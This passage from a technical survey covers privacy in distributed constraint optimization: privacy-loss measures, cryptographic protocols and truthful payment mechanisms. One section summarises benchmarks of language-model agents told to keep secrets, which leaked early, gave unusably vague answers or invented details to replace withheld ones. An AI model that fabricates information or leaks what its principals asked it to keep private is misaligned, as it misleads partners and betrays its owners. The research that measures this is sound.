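B therefore loses a third, a half or two thirds of its privacy towards A from the same message, depending on the measure. The loss also depends on whether the calculation treats the schedule as a whole or each time slot separately. If A learns that exactly one of the two times suits B, two states remain possible, and the losses for the whole schedule are again 0.67, 0.5 and 0.33. When each slot is treated separately, however, B has lost nothing, because either time could still be the one that suits it.

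These measures treat a state as possible until the observer can rule it out completely, so they do not count strong but inconclusive evidence as a loss of privacy. The general framework is more flexible because it lets each agent set its own value on what others believe. Maheswaran and colleagues give the example of a vegetarian who wants coworkers to know about the diet when they order lunch together.

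### Is distributed solving more private than telling one agent everything?

Early constraint solvers sent everything to a central server, which had access to all the agents' private information. *Privatizing Constraint Optimization* (Greenstadt, 2006) explains that concerns about this led to distributed algorithms, which people thought were more private.

Maheswaran and colleagues tested that belief against a simple baseline. If $N$ agents choose one of themselves to solve the problem, the other $N-1$ reveal everything to it and nothing to one another. There are $N(N-1)$ ways to pair an agent with an observer, so the average loss is

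$$\frac{N-1}{N(N-1)} = \frac{1}{N}$$

The test problem had three agents and two meetings, so the baseline was 1/3. The private information was how much each agent valued keeping each time slot free. In OptAPO, an algorithm in which neighbours begin by exchanging their constraints, the privacy loss was at least 2/3. In SyncBB, it was between 0.45 and 0.9 by every measure except the one based on guessing a whole schedule. As the number of possible values for a time slot rose from three to seven, the loss increased from 0.7 to 0.9 when measured by states but fell by about 0.1 when measured by guessing.

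Greenstadt, Pearce and colleagues (2005) found less privacy loss with newer algorithms in *Experimental analysis of privacy loss in DCOP algorithms*, an early version of *Analysis of Privacy Loss in Distributed Constraint Optimization* (Greenstadt, Pearce and Tambe, 2006). They used seven scheduling scenarios with three or four agents and mainly measured the entropy lost per time slot. Adopt, in which agents search at the same time and send cost estimates up a tree, and DPOP both lost less than half as much privacy as the centralised baseline. Adopt did significantly better than the baseline in all seven scenarios and DPOP in six. SyncBB still often lost more privacy than the baseline, mainly because its agents send costs in both directions.

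Adopt agents send many more messages than agents that take turns, but they can lose less privacy. They do not wait for one another, so the receiver of a message often cannot tell how many agents' costs it includes. In one scenario, Adopt's privacy loss was 0.18, compared with 0.22 for SynchID, a similar algorithm in which agents take turns. When receivers knew whose costs each message included, Adopt's loss rose to 0.28.

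A careless implementation can reveal how many rewards a message covers. Adopt works with costs, so a programmer might convert rewards to costs by subtracting each one from a large number such as 1,000. An agent that receives a total of 2,970 could then infer that the message covers three rewards adding up to 30.

These results assume that agents draw only fairly simple conclusions from the cost messages they receive. To test what more thorough inference could reveal, Greenstadt and colleagues ran DPOP on every possible combination of private values and checked which combinations would have produced the messages each agent received. Measured this way, DPOP's privacy loss was about the same as the baseline or worse. DPOP's advantage therefore depends on how much computation the other agents devote to inferring private values, though this calculation took several days even for these small problems,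 and the number of combinations grows exponentially with problem size.

The average also doesn't show how much the best-informed agent learns about the others, which in the centralised approach is everything. Greenstadt and colleagues therefore measured this too, and found that the best-informed agent learned less under every distributed algorithm, including SyncBB, than under the centralised baseline. An agent that mainly fears giving one colleague an advantage has a stronger reason to prefer distributed solving than one that is equally concerned about what each colleague learns.

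The agents also lose privacy unequally. In DPOP and Adopt, the agent at the top lost none and the agent at the bottom lost the most. The earlier example with private costs shows why. Agent y sends x the numbers 4 and 7, and since x knows the cost of a mismatch, it can tell that these are exactly y's private costs. Agent y learns only that x chose a. This reveals that x could not have saved more than 3 by choosing b, but Greenstadt and colleagues counted only what agents could infer from cost messages.

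If more agents were below y, its message would add their costs to its own, which would make each agent's costs harder to work out. For the same reason, DPOP lost more privacy on a tree than on a chain in the tests. A tree lets separate branches work at the same time, but each message covers fewer agents.

### Privacy when costs are asymmetric

In an ADCOP, each agent in a constraint has its own private costs, and an exact algorithm has to add these costs together. Grinshpoun and colleagues measured privacy loss, as a loss of entropy, for their two exact algorithms, SyncABB and the asynchronous ATWB, on random problems with ten agents. ATWB had a lower average loss, but both algorithms revealed a large part of the agents' private information on the harder problems.

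For most of the limits described below, the best-informed agent learned more in ATWB than in SyncABB, even though SyncABB has the higher average privacy loss. In ATWB, agents learn only about those earlier in the order, so the first agent learns nothing and the last ones learn a great deal. In SyncABB, information flows both ways, which raises the average but spreads the knowledge more evenly.

Grinshpoun and colleagues then stopped the search as soon as any agent had learned more than a set share of the private information. They tested this on problems where each agent objected to 30 per cent of the value pairs in its constraints, and on harder ones where it objected to 50 per cent. On the easier problems, solutions improved quickly as the limit rose, and both algorithms reached the optimum at a limit of 60 per cent, with an average privacy loss of only about 10 per cent. On the harder problems,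 some agent usually had to learn everything before the algorithms found the optimum, although the average loss was again much lower. A group may therefore be unable to get an optimal solution while strictly limiting what any one agent learns.

A fixed limit assigns no cost to information revealed below it. Maheswaran and colleagues describe an alternative by Silaghi and Faltings, in which an agent assigns a value to keeping each fact private and stops negotiating when the next fact's value exceeds what the agent could gain from an agreement. Silaghi, Doshi and colleagues, in *Distributed Private Constraint Optimization Problem*, propose combining the cost of lost privacy and the cost of the solution in a single objective, so agents might accept a worse schedule to keep information private.

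Agents can reveal much less in local search. On the problems with 200 agents described earlier, MGM-2 agents revealed most of their costs, because their proposals for joint moves include cost figures, and they kept revealing more throughout the 200 rounds. Agents running ACLS, MCS-MGM and GCA-MGM revealed very little by comparison, nearly all of it in the first few rounds, because these algorithms settle quickly. MCS-MGM still achieved the lowest total costs.

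In these tests, Grinshpoun and colleagues counted only the costs that agents sent one another, not what agents could infer from other messages. In MGM, for instance, agent 2 announces at ax that it could save 3 by moving. Agent 1 then knows that agent 2's cost is 3 higher at ax than at ay, although agent 2 has sent neither cost. The true privacy losses are therefore higher than those measured, including for MCS-MGM and GCA-MGM, whose agents also announce possible savings.

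### Telling language models to keep secrets

Agents that run on language models can write anything to one another, so what they reveal depends on the model as well as on the protocol. *PAC-BENCH* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 100 scenarios in which two agents work for different owners. Each agent has private records and written instructions about what it must not disclose. Together they must produce something such as a schedule in at most 20 turns. In one scenario, a logistics company is looking for a partner but must not reveal its existing contracts.

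Park and colleagues paired four models in every combination. An automated judge checked what share of the task's requirements each pair met (the task score) and whether either agent broke its privacy rules. The table groups the results by the model that started the conversation.

| Starting model | Task score without rules | Task score with rules | All requirements met without rules | All requirements met with rules | All met and no privacy breach |
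|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 92.7 | 89.6 | 81.8% | 71.3% | 54.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 77.6 | 71.8 | 51.0% | 41.3% | 30.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.5 | 48.1 | 31.8% | 33.3% | 19.8% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 69.6 | 65.8 | 39.3% | 46.3% | 18.5% |

Under privacy rules, task scores fell by three to eight points, and the share of fully completed tasks fell for two models but rose for the other two. The table supports a weaker claim than Park and colleagues' conclusion that privacy rules substantially damage collaboration. The agents had more trouble completing the task while keeping every secret. Even when GPT-5.1 started the conversation, they did both only about half the time.

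About three quarters of the most serious breaches occurred within an agent's first three messages. In about 35 per cent of a sample of conversations, agents made the opposite mistake and were too vague for their partners to use what they said. Others made up details to replace those they had to withhold, which caused 41 per cent of the failed tasks in the sample. Agents found it harder to avoid repeating an exact value than to avoid revealing something about a particular part of their records. Asking them to reason step by step about the rules did not help overall.

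### Does revealing more lead to better coordination?

*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measures what a solution costs each agent, which PAC-BENCH does not, and its task is much closer to a DCOP. Five agents each keep a private calendar with 16 slots, and five meetings arrive one after another, each with three participants. The agents exchange messages and then book slots independently. A meeting succeeds only if all three participants book the same slot without disrupting earlier meetings.

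Agents may have to move an errand to make room. In half of the 90 tasks, every errand costs 1 to move, and in the other half the costs are 1, 2 or 3. The agents see the varied costs as 1, 10 and 100, because in pilot runs they often ignored the smaller differences. They are instructed not to share their cost functions and to describe difficulty only in general terms.

After each round, Zou and colleagues ask each agent how its beliefs about every slot in the other calendars have changed. They count only changes in the right direction, scaled so that the largest possible change counts as one slot, and subtract an allowance of five slots per game for necessary communication. Excess cost is how much more an agent paid than in the best schedule that a program with full information could find for the same meetings. These are the results with varied costs, ordered by privacy loss:

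| Model | Privacy loss (slots) | Meetings scheduled | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.49 | 77.0% | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.60 | 76.8% | 1.49 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.21 | 78.5% | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.10 | 81.7% | 0.36 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 8.56 | 79.3% | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.85 | 84.2% | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15.27 | 84.4% | 0.38 |

Models that revealed more generally scheduled more meetings. This also held, though less consistently, when all errands cost the same. It doesn't prove that revealing more helped, because the agents worked in mixed teams and participants learn something about one another's calendars simply by agreeing on a slot.

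Excess cost shows no such pattern, and Llama 4 Maverick combines the lowest cost with the lowest privacy loss. But excess cost covers only the meetings that agents managed to schedule, so failed meetings add nothing to it. Zou and colleagues also report results for agents that got all their meetings scheduled, combining both kinds of task and apparently using the larger cost scale. Among these agents, the two models that revealed least had the highest excess cost per meeting, with GPT-5.4 Mini at 6.00 and Llama at 1.62. DeepSeek and Qwen had the lowest, at 0.27.

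The privacy figures are probably too low, since a separate language model that read the same messages found about two and a half times as much leakage. They also measure only what agents learned about which slots were occupied, not what they learned about the cost of freeing them.

Sending more messages did not reliably lower costs. Speaking first about a meeting made an agent lose more privacy, an average of 4.71 slots compared with 3.78 for the others, but made no clear difference to its cost.

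Stronger evidence that disclosure helps comes from ordinary programs that Zou and colleagues ran on the same tasks. In one protocol, an agent offers slots and the others score each of them. Its open version offers up to 12 slots at a time, while its private version offers at most two and gives up sooner. With varied costs, the open version scheduled 99.1 per cent of the meetings at an excess cost of 0.46, and the private version scheduled 48.9 per cent at an excess cost of 2.08. In another protocol, the participants send one agent their costs for every slot. This scheduled every meeting at an excess cost of 0.32, but the language models' instructions forbid that kind of disclosure.

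GPT-5.4 Mini's results suggest that the kind of information an agent shares matters as well as the amount. It proposed slots about as often as the other models and reported its availability at least as often, but it mentioned its own costs or constraints much less often (6.3 per cent compared with 29.2 per cent). The other agents could find out when it was free, but they had little information about its costs or constraints when deciding who should move an errand. When costs varied, its excess burden differed more from the group's average than any other model's.

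## Can agents find the joint optimum without revealing their costs?

One protocol in the calendar tests scheduled every meeting, but the participants had to send all their costs to a single agent. Cryptography lets agents add and compare numbers that none of them can read, so they can find the same optimum without revealing their costs. Searching this way takes much longer than an ordinary search, and it cannot hide what agents can work out from the solution.

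### Adding hidden numbers

Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 have costs of 4, 7 and 2 for some outcome and want to know only the total. They agree to add modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits of any sum. Each agent splits its cost into three shares. Two are random numbers from 0 to 99, and the third makes the shares add up to the cost. The agent keeps one share and sends one to each of the others.

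| | Share for agent 1 | Share for agent 2 | Share for agent 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1's cost** | 61 | 90 | 53 | 204 → 4 |
| **Agent 2's cost** | 25 | 38 | 44 | 107 → 7 |
| **Agent 3's cost** | 80 | 13 | 9 | 102 → 2 |
| **Total, modulo 100** | 66 | 41 | 6 | 113 → 13 |

Each agent adds up the three shares it now holds, modulo 100, and announces the result. The announced numbers are 66, 41 and 6, which add up to 13 modulo 100, so the total cost is 13. Agent 1 has seen only one share of agent 2's cost, 25, and that share was equally likely whatever the cost was. Agent 1 can subtract its own cost of 4 from the total to learn that the other two costs add up to 9, but it can't tell how the 9 is divided.

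Agents can also add encrypted numbers. In a public-key system, anyone can encrypt a number with an agent's public key, but only that agent can decrypt it. In the Paillier system, which many of these protocols use, multiplying two encrypted numbers gives an encryption of their sum:

$$E(m_1) \cdot E(m_2) = E(m_1 + m_2)$$

Raising an encrypted number to the power $c$ multiplies the hidden number by $c$. The system also adds randomness to each encryption, so nobody can identify a number by encrypting guesses and comparing the results.

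Tassa, Grinshpoun and Yanai (2019), in *A Privacy Preserving Collusion Secure DCOP Algorithm*, use this to look up the cost of two agents' choices when neither knows what the other has chosen. Suppose agent 1 in the meeting problem has picked one o'clock. It encrypts a 0 for seven o'clock and a 1 for one o'clock, and sends both to agent 2. Agent 2 has picked seven, so the cost is 9 if agent 1 has done the same and 110 if not. Agent 2 subtracts a random number, say 70, from both costs. Modulo 1,000, this gives 939 and 40. It then computes

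$$E(0)^{939} \cdot E(1)^{40} = E(40)$$

and sends the result to agent 1, which decrypts it. Agent 1 now has 40 and agent 2 has 70. These are two shares of the correct cost, 110, but neither agent knows that cost or the other's choice.

### Comparing hidden numbers

To find an optimum, agents also have to compare totals. Andrew Yao described the basic problem in 1982, using two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. The usual solutions need a lot of encryption. Grinshpoun and Tassa (2016), in *P-SyncBB*, use a method that takes less computation but needs a helper. The two agents agree on a secret random multiplier, multiply their numbers by it and send the results to the helper, which tells them whose is larger. Because the helper does not know the multiplier, it cannot tell how far apart the original numbers are.

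With these tools, agents could in principle add up the costs of each possible outcome in hidden form and choose the outcome with the lowest total. Marius Silaghi and Debasis Mitra proposed a method of this kind in 2004, but Grinshpoun and Tassa point out that it works only for very small problems. Practical protocols therefore add cryptography to an ordinary algorithm. Yokoo, Suzuki and Hirayama did this in 2002 for problems where each combination is either allowed or forbidden. Their agents send encrypted constraints to several servers, which jointly run a backtracking search without being able to read the constraints.

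### What is hidden, and from whom?

Agents may want to hide who is taking part, as well as their costs, the links between them and their final choices. Léauté and Faltings (2014), in *Protecting Privacy through Distributed Computation in Multi-agent Decision Making*, give the example of a chief executive who has to schedule separate meetings with a journalist and the head of another company. If the journalist learned that the other executive was involved, the companies' plans to merge could leak.

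The table shows what the main protocols hide, according to their designers and later comparisons.

| Protocol | Underlying algorithm | Identities | Network | Costs | Final choices | Secure if agents collude? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-DPOP⁺ | DPOP | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| P³ᐟ²-DPOP⁺ | DPOP | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| P²-DPOP⁺ | DPOP | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
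| P-SyncBB | SyncBB | No | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No |
| PC-SyncBB | SyncBB | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | If fewer than half do |
| P-Max-Sum | Max-sum | With an extension | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| MD-Max-Sum | Max-sum | Not claimed | Yes | Yes | Yes | If most mediators are honest |
| P-DSA | DSA | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | If fewer than half do |

These protocols hide costs only from agents outside the constraint. They were designed for symmetric problems, in which everyone involved in a constraint already knows its cost, so they would not help the two agents in the table with unequal costs, who want to hide their costs from each other. The older method of giving agents copies of their neighbours' variables avoids this limitation, and Grinshpoun and Tassa used it to schedule meetings. Grinshpoun, Tassa and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy preserving region optimal algorithms for symmetric and asymmetric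 DCOPs*, handle asymmetric costs directly with a form of local search.

AsymDPOP, the version of DPOP for asymmetric costs, offers some protection without cryptography. An agent that sent its parent a separate cost table for each constraint would reveal its private costs directly, so Deng and colleagues have it add tables together first, which takes more memory. This hides the exact costs, but not all the differences between them. If a table is the sum of one constraint with the parent and one with a more distant ancestor, the parent can take two entries that differ only in its own value and subtract one from the other. The ancestor's part cancels out, and the parent learns exactly how much more one of its values costs the agent than another.

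### A private search, step by step

P-SyncBB adds cryptography to SyncBB, the search in which agents take turns extending a partial assignment and abandon it once its cost reaches the bound. The main idea of P-SyncBB is to separate knowledge of costs from knowledge of choices. Agent 1 knows the bound but not the other agents' choices. Each later agent knows the choices made before its own, but not the bound or the total cost so far.

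Suppose there are five agents, the bound is 11, and the choices of agents 2 and 3 have added 5 and 4 to the cost. Agent 4 is considering a value that would add 4 more, bringing the total to 13. The agents should reject this value because it exceeds the bound, but none of them may see that total. All shares are modulo 1,000.

1. Agent 2 splits its 5 into 310, which it keeps, and 695, which it sends to agent 3. Agent 3 splits its 4 into 894, which it keeps, and 110, which it sends to agent 2.
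2. Agent 2 adds up its shares and sends agent 1 the result, 420. Agent 3 does the same and sends agent 4 its result, 589. These two numbers are shares of 9.
3. Agent 4 adds its own 4, which makes 593, and then a random mask of 300. It sends the result, 893, to agent 1.
4. Agent 1 adds its 420 and subtracts the bound, which gives 1,302.
5. Agent 4 needs to know whether the two shares add up to more than 1,000. Agent 1 sends its 1,302 to a helper, and agent 4 sends its mask plus another random number. The helper's comparison shows that they do, so agent 4 raises its mask to 1,300.
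6. The cost has reached the bound if agent 1's number is at least as large as agent 4's mask. They choose a secret multiplier, say 2.5. Agent 1 sends the helper 3,255. Agent 4 first subtracts a random fraction, 0.4, so that the helper cannot recognise a tie, and then sends 3,249. The helper reports that agent 1's number is larger, and agent 4 rejects the value.

Grinshpoun and Tassa analyse the two comparisons separately and suggest agent 2 as the helper. But if agent 2 helps with both, it can undo the protection. It has seen 1,302 in step 5 and 3,255 in step 6, so it can divide the second by the first to get the multiplier, 2.5. Dividing 3,249 by 2.5 gives 1,299.6, which is 2.4 less than 1,302, so agent 2 knows that the cost exceeds the bound by 2. Using agent 3 as the helper for the second comparison would prevent this.

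When the agents reach a complete assignment, a secure sum gives agent 1 the total cost. Every other agent sends agent 1 its current choice, encrypted with its own key, and agent 1 stores these if the total is the lowest so far. At the end, agent 1 multiplies each encrypted choice from the best assignment by a fresh encryption of zero, which changes the encrypted message but not the choice inside it, and returns it to the agent that sent it. Otherwise an agent could recognise when it had sent that message and work out what the agents before it had chosen.

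The search still reveals some information. From the fifth agent onwards, agents receive only partial assignments whose cost is below the bound, so they can infer that the missing ones cost more. The running time also gives a rough idea of how much the agents ruled out. Grinshpoun and Tassa suggest that agents could randomly ignore some of their rejections, which would hide more but slow the search.

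### How much time does privacy cost?

Grinshpoun and Tassa compared the privacy-preserving P-SyncBB with ordinary SyncBB on random problems with nine agents and nine values each, and on colouring problems with 16 agents and three colours. P-SyncBB took a little over ten times as long on both. Its agents sent about 30 times as many messages on the random problems and 60 to 70 times as many on the colouring problems.

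Léauté and Faltings chose DPOP because its running time does not depend on how hard the constraints are to satisfy, so an observer learns nothing from the running time. DPOP agents also need to exchange messages only with their neighbours, so it is possible to hide who else is involved. The private versions replace variables' names with codenames and add random numbers to the tables. These versions were built for constraints that only allow or forbid combinations of values, but Léauté and Faltings explain how to extend them to DCOPs. They also dispute the earlier finding that a tree is worse for privacy than a chain, saying it holds only if the agents know the shape of the tree.

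The codenames make the tables larger, because agents cannot tell when two columns refer to the same variable. In Grinshpoun and Tassa's tests, even P-DPOP⁺, the fastest and least private of the three, ran out of its eight gigabytes of memory on some random problems with more than six agents. For colouring problems, the limit was about nine agents. On dense networks, a private search that tried every assignment was faster. P-SyncBB outperformed P-DPOP⁺ in almost every test, though it does not hide which agents are taking part.

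### Agents that share what they know

P-SyncBB is secure only if agents do not pool their information. In the example, agent 1 holds 420 and agent 4 holds 589. If they combine these numbers, they learn that the first three agents' choices cost 9.

Tassa and colleagues' protocol, PC-SyncBB, remains secure as long as fewer than half of the agents collude. Agents do not tell each other their choices. Each pair of neighbours uses the encrypted lookup described above to split the cost of its constraint into shares, and all the agents hold shares of the bound. They then compare the total cost with the bound, using a general method for computing on hidden inputs. Each agent also tries its values in a secret random order, so the others cannot tell which value it has just rejected.

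A single comparison took about 7 milliseconds with five agents and 139 milliseconds with 19, mostly for preparation that the agents can do in advance. But a search needs a great many comparisons. On random problems with seven agents and six values, P-SyncBB took roughly 100 times as long as SyncBB, and PC-SyncBB took roughly 100 times as long as P-SyncBB, or about ten times as long if preparation is excluded. The later journal version, *PC-SyncBB* (2021), reports reasonable running times for up to 19 agents and adds a faster variant that protects only against smaller coalitions.

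A privacy guarantee that holds only against fewer than half of the agents is worthless when there are just two, because each agent is half of the group. Two agents would need outside help, such as the mediators in *Privacy preserving solution of DCOPs by mediation* (Kogan, Tassa and Grinshpoun, 2023). These external servers do the whole computation without being able to read the costs or the solution.

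The mediators use a form of secret sharing that Adi Shamir invented. With three mediators, an agent hides each number as the starting height of a random straight line. To share a cost of 7, for example, it might pick a line that rises by 5 at each step and give each mediator one of the next three heights, 12, 17 and 22. Any two mediators could draw the line and find the 7 at its start, but one alone learns nothing, because a line through its point could start at any height. The real calculation is modulo a large prime. If the mediators add their shares of two numbers, they get shares of the sum. Multiplying takes an extra exchange of messages, and comparing two numbers takes thousands of multiplications.

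Kogan and colleagues' protocol, MD-Max-Sum, runs Max-sum on these shares. The agents also add fake zero-cost constraints so that the mediators cannot tell which agents are really connected. Kogan and colleagues prove that this does not change the solution. MD-Max-Sum was much faster than PC-SyncBB, although Max-sum does not guarantee an optimum. The protocol also suits sensors with little battery power, because they can stop working once they have sent their shares. The agents have to trust that most of the mediators will not collude, a weaker requirement than trusting one central server with everything.

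### Larger problems

For larger networks, researchers have added cryptography to algorithms that find a good solution but don't guarantee the best one. *Privacy Preserving Implementation of the Max-Sum Algorithm and its Variants* (Tassa, Grinshpoun and Zivan, 2017) describes the earlier private version of Max-sum, which splits every message into two shares, one for each of the two agents concerned, and uses encryption to compute the next round's shares from the current ones.

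*Privacy Preserving Solution of DCOPs by Local Search* (Goldklang, Grinshpoun and Tassa, 2025) does the same for DSA, in which each agent switches to its best response with a fixed probability. In the paper's algorithm, P-DSA, each agent distributes shares of the costs its current value would create with each value the others might pick. It also sends shares of zeros for agents with which it has no constraint. The agents add these shares, use secure comparisons to find each agent's lowest-cost value, and send their shares of the answer to that agent alone. The agents make the same moves as in ordinary DSA.

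The table shows average costs after three minutes on random problems with ten values per agent and constraints between 40 per cent of the pairs of agents. The last column is the expected cost of random choices, calculated from how Goldklang and colleagues generated the problems.

| Agents | P-DSA | P-Max-Sum | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27 | 59 | 90 |
| 30 | 494 | 763 | 870 |
| 50 | 1,822 | 2,299 | 2,450 |
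| 70 | 4,112 | No result | 4,830 |
| 100 | 9,087 | No result | 9,900 |

Goldklang and colleagues emphasise that P-DSA solved problems with 100 agents in three minutes, whereas earlier cryptographic protocols had been tested with at most 24. But its solutions for 100 agents cost only about 8 per cent less than random choices, presumably because the agents had time for very few rounds. With 30 agents, its solutions cost 43 per cent less than random choices. All the agents ran on one desktop computer, so they might complete more rounds on separate machines. Goldklang and colleagues do not report how long ordinary DSA took.

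### What the answer gives away

Grinshpoun and Tassa call a protocol perfectly secure if agents learn nothing beyond what they can infer from their own inputs and the result. That can still be a lot. Suppose the two agents with unequal costs use such a protocol, and it selects ax. Agent 1 knows that its own cost is 3 at ax and 6 at ay. Since no outcome has a lower total than ax,

$$3 + c_2(ax) \le 6 + c_2(ay)$$

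Agent 1 can therefore infer that, when it plays a, x costs agent 2 at most 3 more than y. The true difference is 3. By the same reasoning, agent 2 learns that switching to y would cost agent 1 at least 3. If the protocol also reveals the total cost of 7, agent 1 can subtract its own 3 to find that agent 2's cost is 4.

The protocol could give each agent only its own choice. If agent 1 is given a, it learns that the lowest total cost with a is no higher than the lowest with b, but not whether agent 2 will play x or y. This helps only if the agents cannot observe each other's choices afterwards. In meeting scheduling, for example, everyone who attends a meeting learns its time.

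A larger group hides each member's costs better, because an agent can infer something only about the others' combined costs. Running the protocol repeatedly reveals more. Suppose agent 1's costs change the following week, so that ay costs it only 2 more than ax, and the protocol now selects ay. If agent 2's costs are still the same, agent 1 can conclude that x costs agent 2 between 2 and 3 more than y.

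### Following the rules is not the same as telling the truth

All these protocols assume that agents are honest but curious, meaning that they follow the rules but try to learn as much as they can from the messages they receive. In the secure sum at the beginning, agent 3 could break the rules by announcing 96 instead of 6. The total would then be 3 instead of 13, and the other agents couldn't tell. Some protocols guard against such cheating, but Kogan and colleagues note that they are usually much less efficient.

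Even an agent that follows every rule can start from a false cost. Léauté and Faltings say that their assumption does not rule this out, and they treat it as a separate problem. They also point out that lying about constraints is risky. An agent that hides some of its objections may end up with a solution it cannot use, and one that invents objections may leave the group with no solution. With costs instead of strict constraints, an exaggeration is less likely to backfire so badly. Agent 2 could have split a cost of 20 into shares instead of its real cost of 7. The secure sum would still have worked, giving a total of 26, and nobody could have questioned the 20 because no other agent sees it.

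## What happens when agents misreport their costs or pursue another objective?

Secure protocols can keep an agent's costs hidden, but they cannot check that those costs are true. A self-interested agent can therefore report false costs to steer the group towards the outcome it prefers. Payments can remove the reason to lie, though they are often expensive. Payments also work only on agents that want to keep their own costs down, so a group whose members may have other aims has to monitor them instead.

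### Steering the group with a false report

In the two-agent table with unequal costs, agents 1 and 2 have costs of 3 and 4 at ax, and 6 and 1 at ay, so both outcomes total 7. If agent 2 reports a cost of 5 at ax instead of 4, the reported total there rises to 8 and the group picks ay, where agent 2's actual cost is only 1 and agent 1's is 6. If instead agent 1 reports 7 rather than 6 at ay, the group picks ax, where agent 1's cost is 3.

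If both agents lie by 1, the two outcomes tie again, and each agent has a reason to exaggerate more. But if agent 2 reports 7 at ax and agent 1 reports 9 at ay, both outcomes have a reported total of 10, so the group picks bx, which has a total of 9. The real costs at bx are 7 and 2, so both agents are worse off than at ay.

An agent can also gain by lying when the constraints are symmetric, as long as agents have private costs. In the earlier example with players x and y, the total cost is 6 at aa and 8 at bb. If x reports that a costs it 5 instead of 2, the total at aa appears to be 9, and the group picks bb. As a result, x's cost falls by 1 and y's rises by 3.

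In DPOP, agents also pass on information about one another, which gives them more ways to cheat. In Petcu and colleagues' meeting-scheduling examples, an employee could exaggerate how much better two o'clock is than nine, claim that a colleague strongly prefers two o'clock, or tell the others that a different meeting has already taken the nine o'clock slot.

### Charging agents for the costs they impose

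The standard remedy is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, named after three economists. The agents report their costs, and the mechanism picks the outcome $s^*$ with the lowest reported total. It then charges agent $i$

$$t_i = \sum_{j \ne i} \hat{c}_j(s^*) - \sum_{j \ne i} \hat{c}_j(s^{-i})$$

where $\hat{c}_j$ is the cost that agent $j$ reports and $s^{-i}$ is the outcome that would be best for the others if the mechanism ignored agent $i$'s costs. The charge is the extra cost that the others bear because the mechanism takes agent $i$ into account. It is never negative, because no outcome is better for the others than $s^{-i}$.

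To see why honesty is best, add the charge to the agent's true cost:

$$c_i(s^*) + \sum_{j \ne i} \hat{c}_j(s^*) - \sum_{j \ne i} \hat{c}_j(s^{-i})$$

Agent $i$'s report has no effect on the last term, so the agent wants to minimise the first two, which add up to its true cost plus the others' reported costs. If the agent is honest, the mechanism minimises this same sum. A false report can only leave the sum unchanged or raise it. This holds whatever the others report, so an agent does not have to guess whether they are honest.

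To apply this to the two-agent table, we must define what it means to ignore an agent that controls one of the two choices. Suppose the other agent then makes both. Agent 2 alone would pick ay, at a cost of 1, and agent 1 alone would pick ax, at a cost of 3.

| Outcome chosen | Agent 1's cost plus charge | Agent 2's cost plus charge | Money that leaves the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ax** | 3 + (4 − 1) = 6 | 4 + (3 − 3) = 4 | 3 |
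| **ay** | 6 + (1 − 1) = 6 | 1 + (6 − 3) = 4 | 3 |

Agent 2 no longer gains by lying. Its false report still leads to ay, but the charge of 3 brings its net cost back to 4. However, the pair's total cost is now 10, including the 3 that goes to whoever runs the mechanism. Both agents would rather play selfishly than take part, because their expected costs in the mixed equilibrium were 5.4 and 3.33.

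Petcu and colleagues state that agents will always take part in the VCG mechanism, because nobody's net utility is negative. That is true if an agent never gets less than zero from the outcome that the others would choose without it, as in an auction where losing bidders get nothing. But their model also allows negative utilities, and then the guarantee is weaker. Since $s^*$ has the lowest total cost, an honest agent's net cost is at most $c_i(s^{-i})$, its cost at the outcome that the others would choose without it. In this example, the bound is 6 for agent 1 (at ay) and 4 for agent 2 (at ax), and both agents' net costs equal it. Agents can therefore still do worse under the mechanism than in selfish play.

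The charges are often smaller. In the symmetric example, an honest x pays nothing and y pays 1. If x lied to get bb, it would save 1 but pay 3.

The proof of honesty also assumes that agents don't coordinate their lies. Suppose both agents in the table claim that ax costs them nothing and that every other outcome costs 10. The mechanism picks ax and charges nobody, so agent 1's net cost falls from 6 to 3 and agent 2's stays at 4. If they first toss a coin to choose between ax and ay, then lie in the same way to get the chosen outcome, their average costs fall to 4.5 and 2.5. Only the recipient of the charges loses here, but in a larger group two colluding agents could gain at the expense of the others. An agent may also gain by taking part under several names.

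### Running the mechanism without a centre

VCG normally relies on a trusted centre that collects all the reports and does the calculations. In M-DPOP, which Petcu and colleagues published in 2008, the agents do the calculations themselves and need only a trusted bank to collect the charges. The difficulty is that an agent's charge depends on how the others would fare without it. An agent that helped to work this out would try to make its own influence look small. The simplest version of the protocol therefore leaves it out:

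1. All the agents run DPOP together and find the best outcome.
2. For each agent in turn, the others run DPOP again and ignore that agent's costs and messages.
3. Each of the others compares its own results in the two solutions and reports the difference to the bank.
4. The bank adds up these reports and charges the agent that was left out.

Each agent can work out its part of the charge from its own costs and the choices that affect it, so nobody needs to see all the costs. Petcu and colleagues prove that no agent can gain by departing from the protocol at any step, including the calculations and the messages, as long as all the others follow it. This guarantee is weaker than that of the centralised mechanism, where honesty is best whatever the others do. They also assume that agents cannot use several identities, that something enforces the final decision, and that agents follow the protocol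 whenever they have nothing to gain by breaking it.

With a hundred agents, the simple version has to solve 101 problems. The full version saves work by reusing messages from the first run. If the excluded agent controls no variables in a branch of the tree, it cannot have influenced the messages from that branch, so the other agents can safely reuse them.

Petcu and colleagues tested this on meeting scheduling in a hierarchical organisation with 10 to 100 agents, each attending one to five meetings. In the simple version, the number of messages grew roughly with the square of the number of agents. In the full version, it grew only slightly faster than the number of agents, and 100 agents sent almost ten times fewer messages than in the simple version. The agents could reuse up to 87 per cent of the work, and this share rose with the size of the problem because each person in a large organisation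 affects only a small part of the schedule.

The method worked less well in auctions where each agent wanted a random bundle of three out of 50 goods. Almost all the work was reusable with 5 agents, but only about 20 per cent was with 40, because so many bids overlapped that the tree was almost a chain. Leaving out an agent near the bottom then invalidated most of the messages above it.

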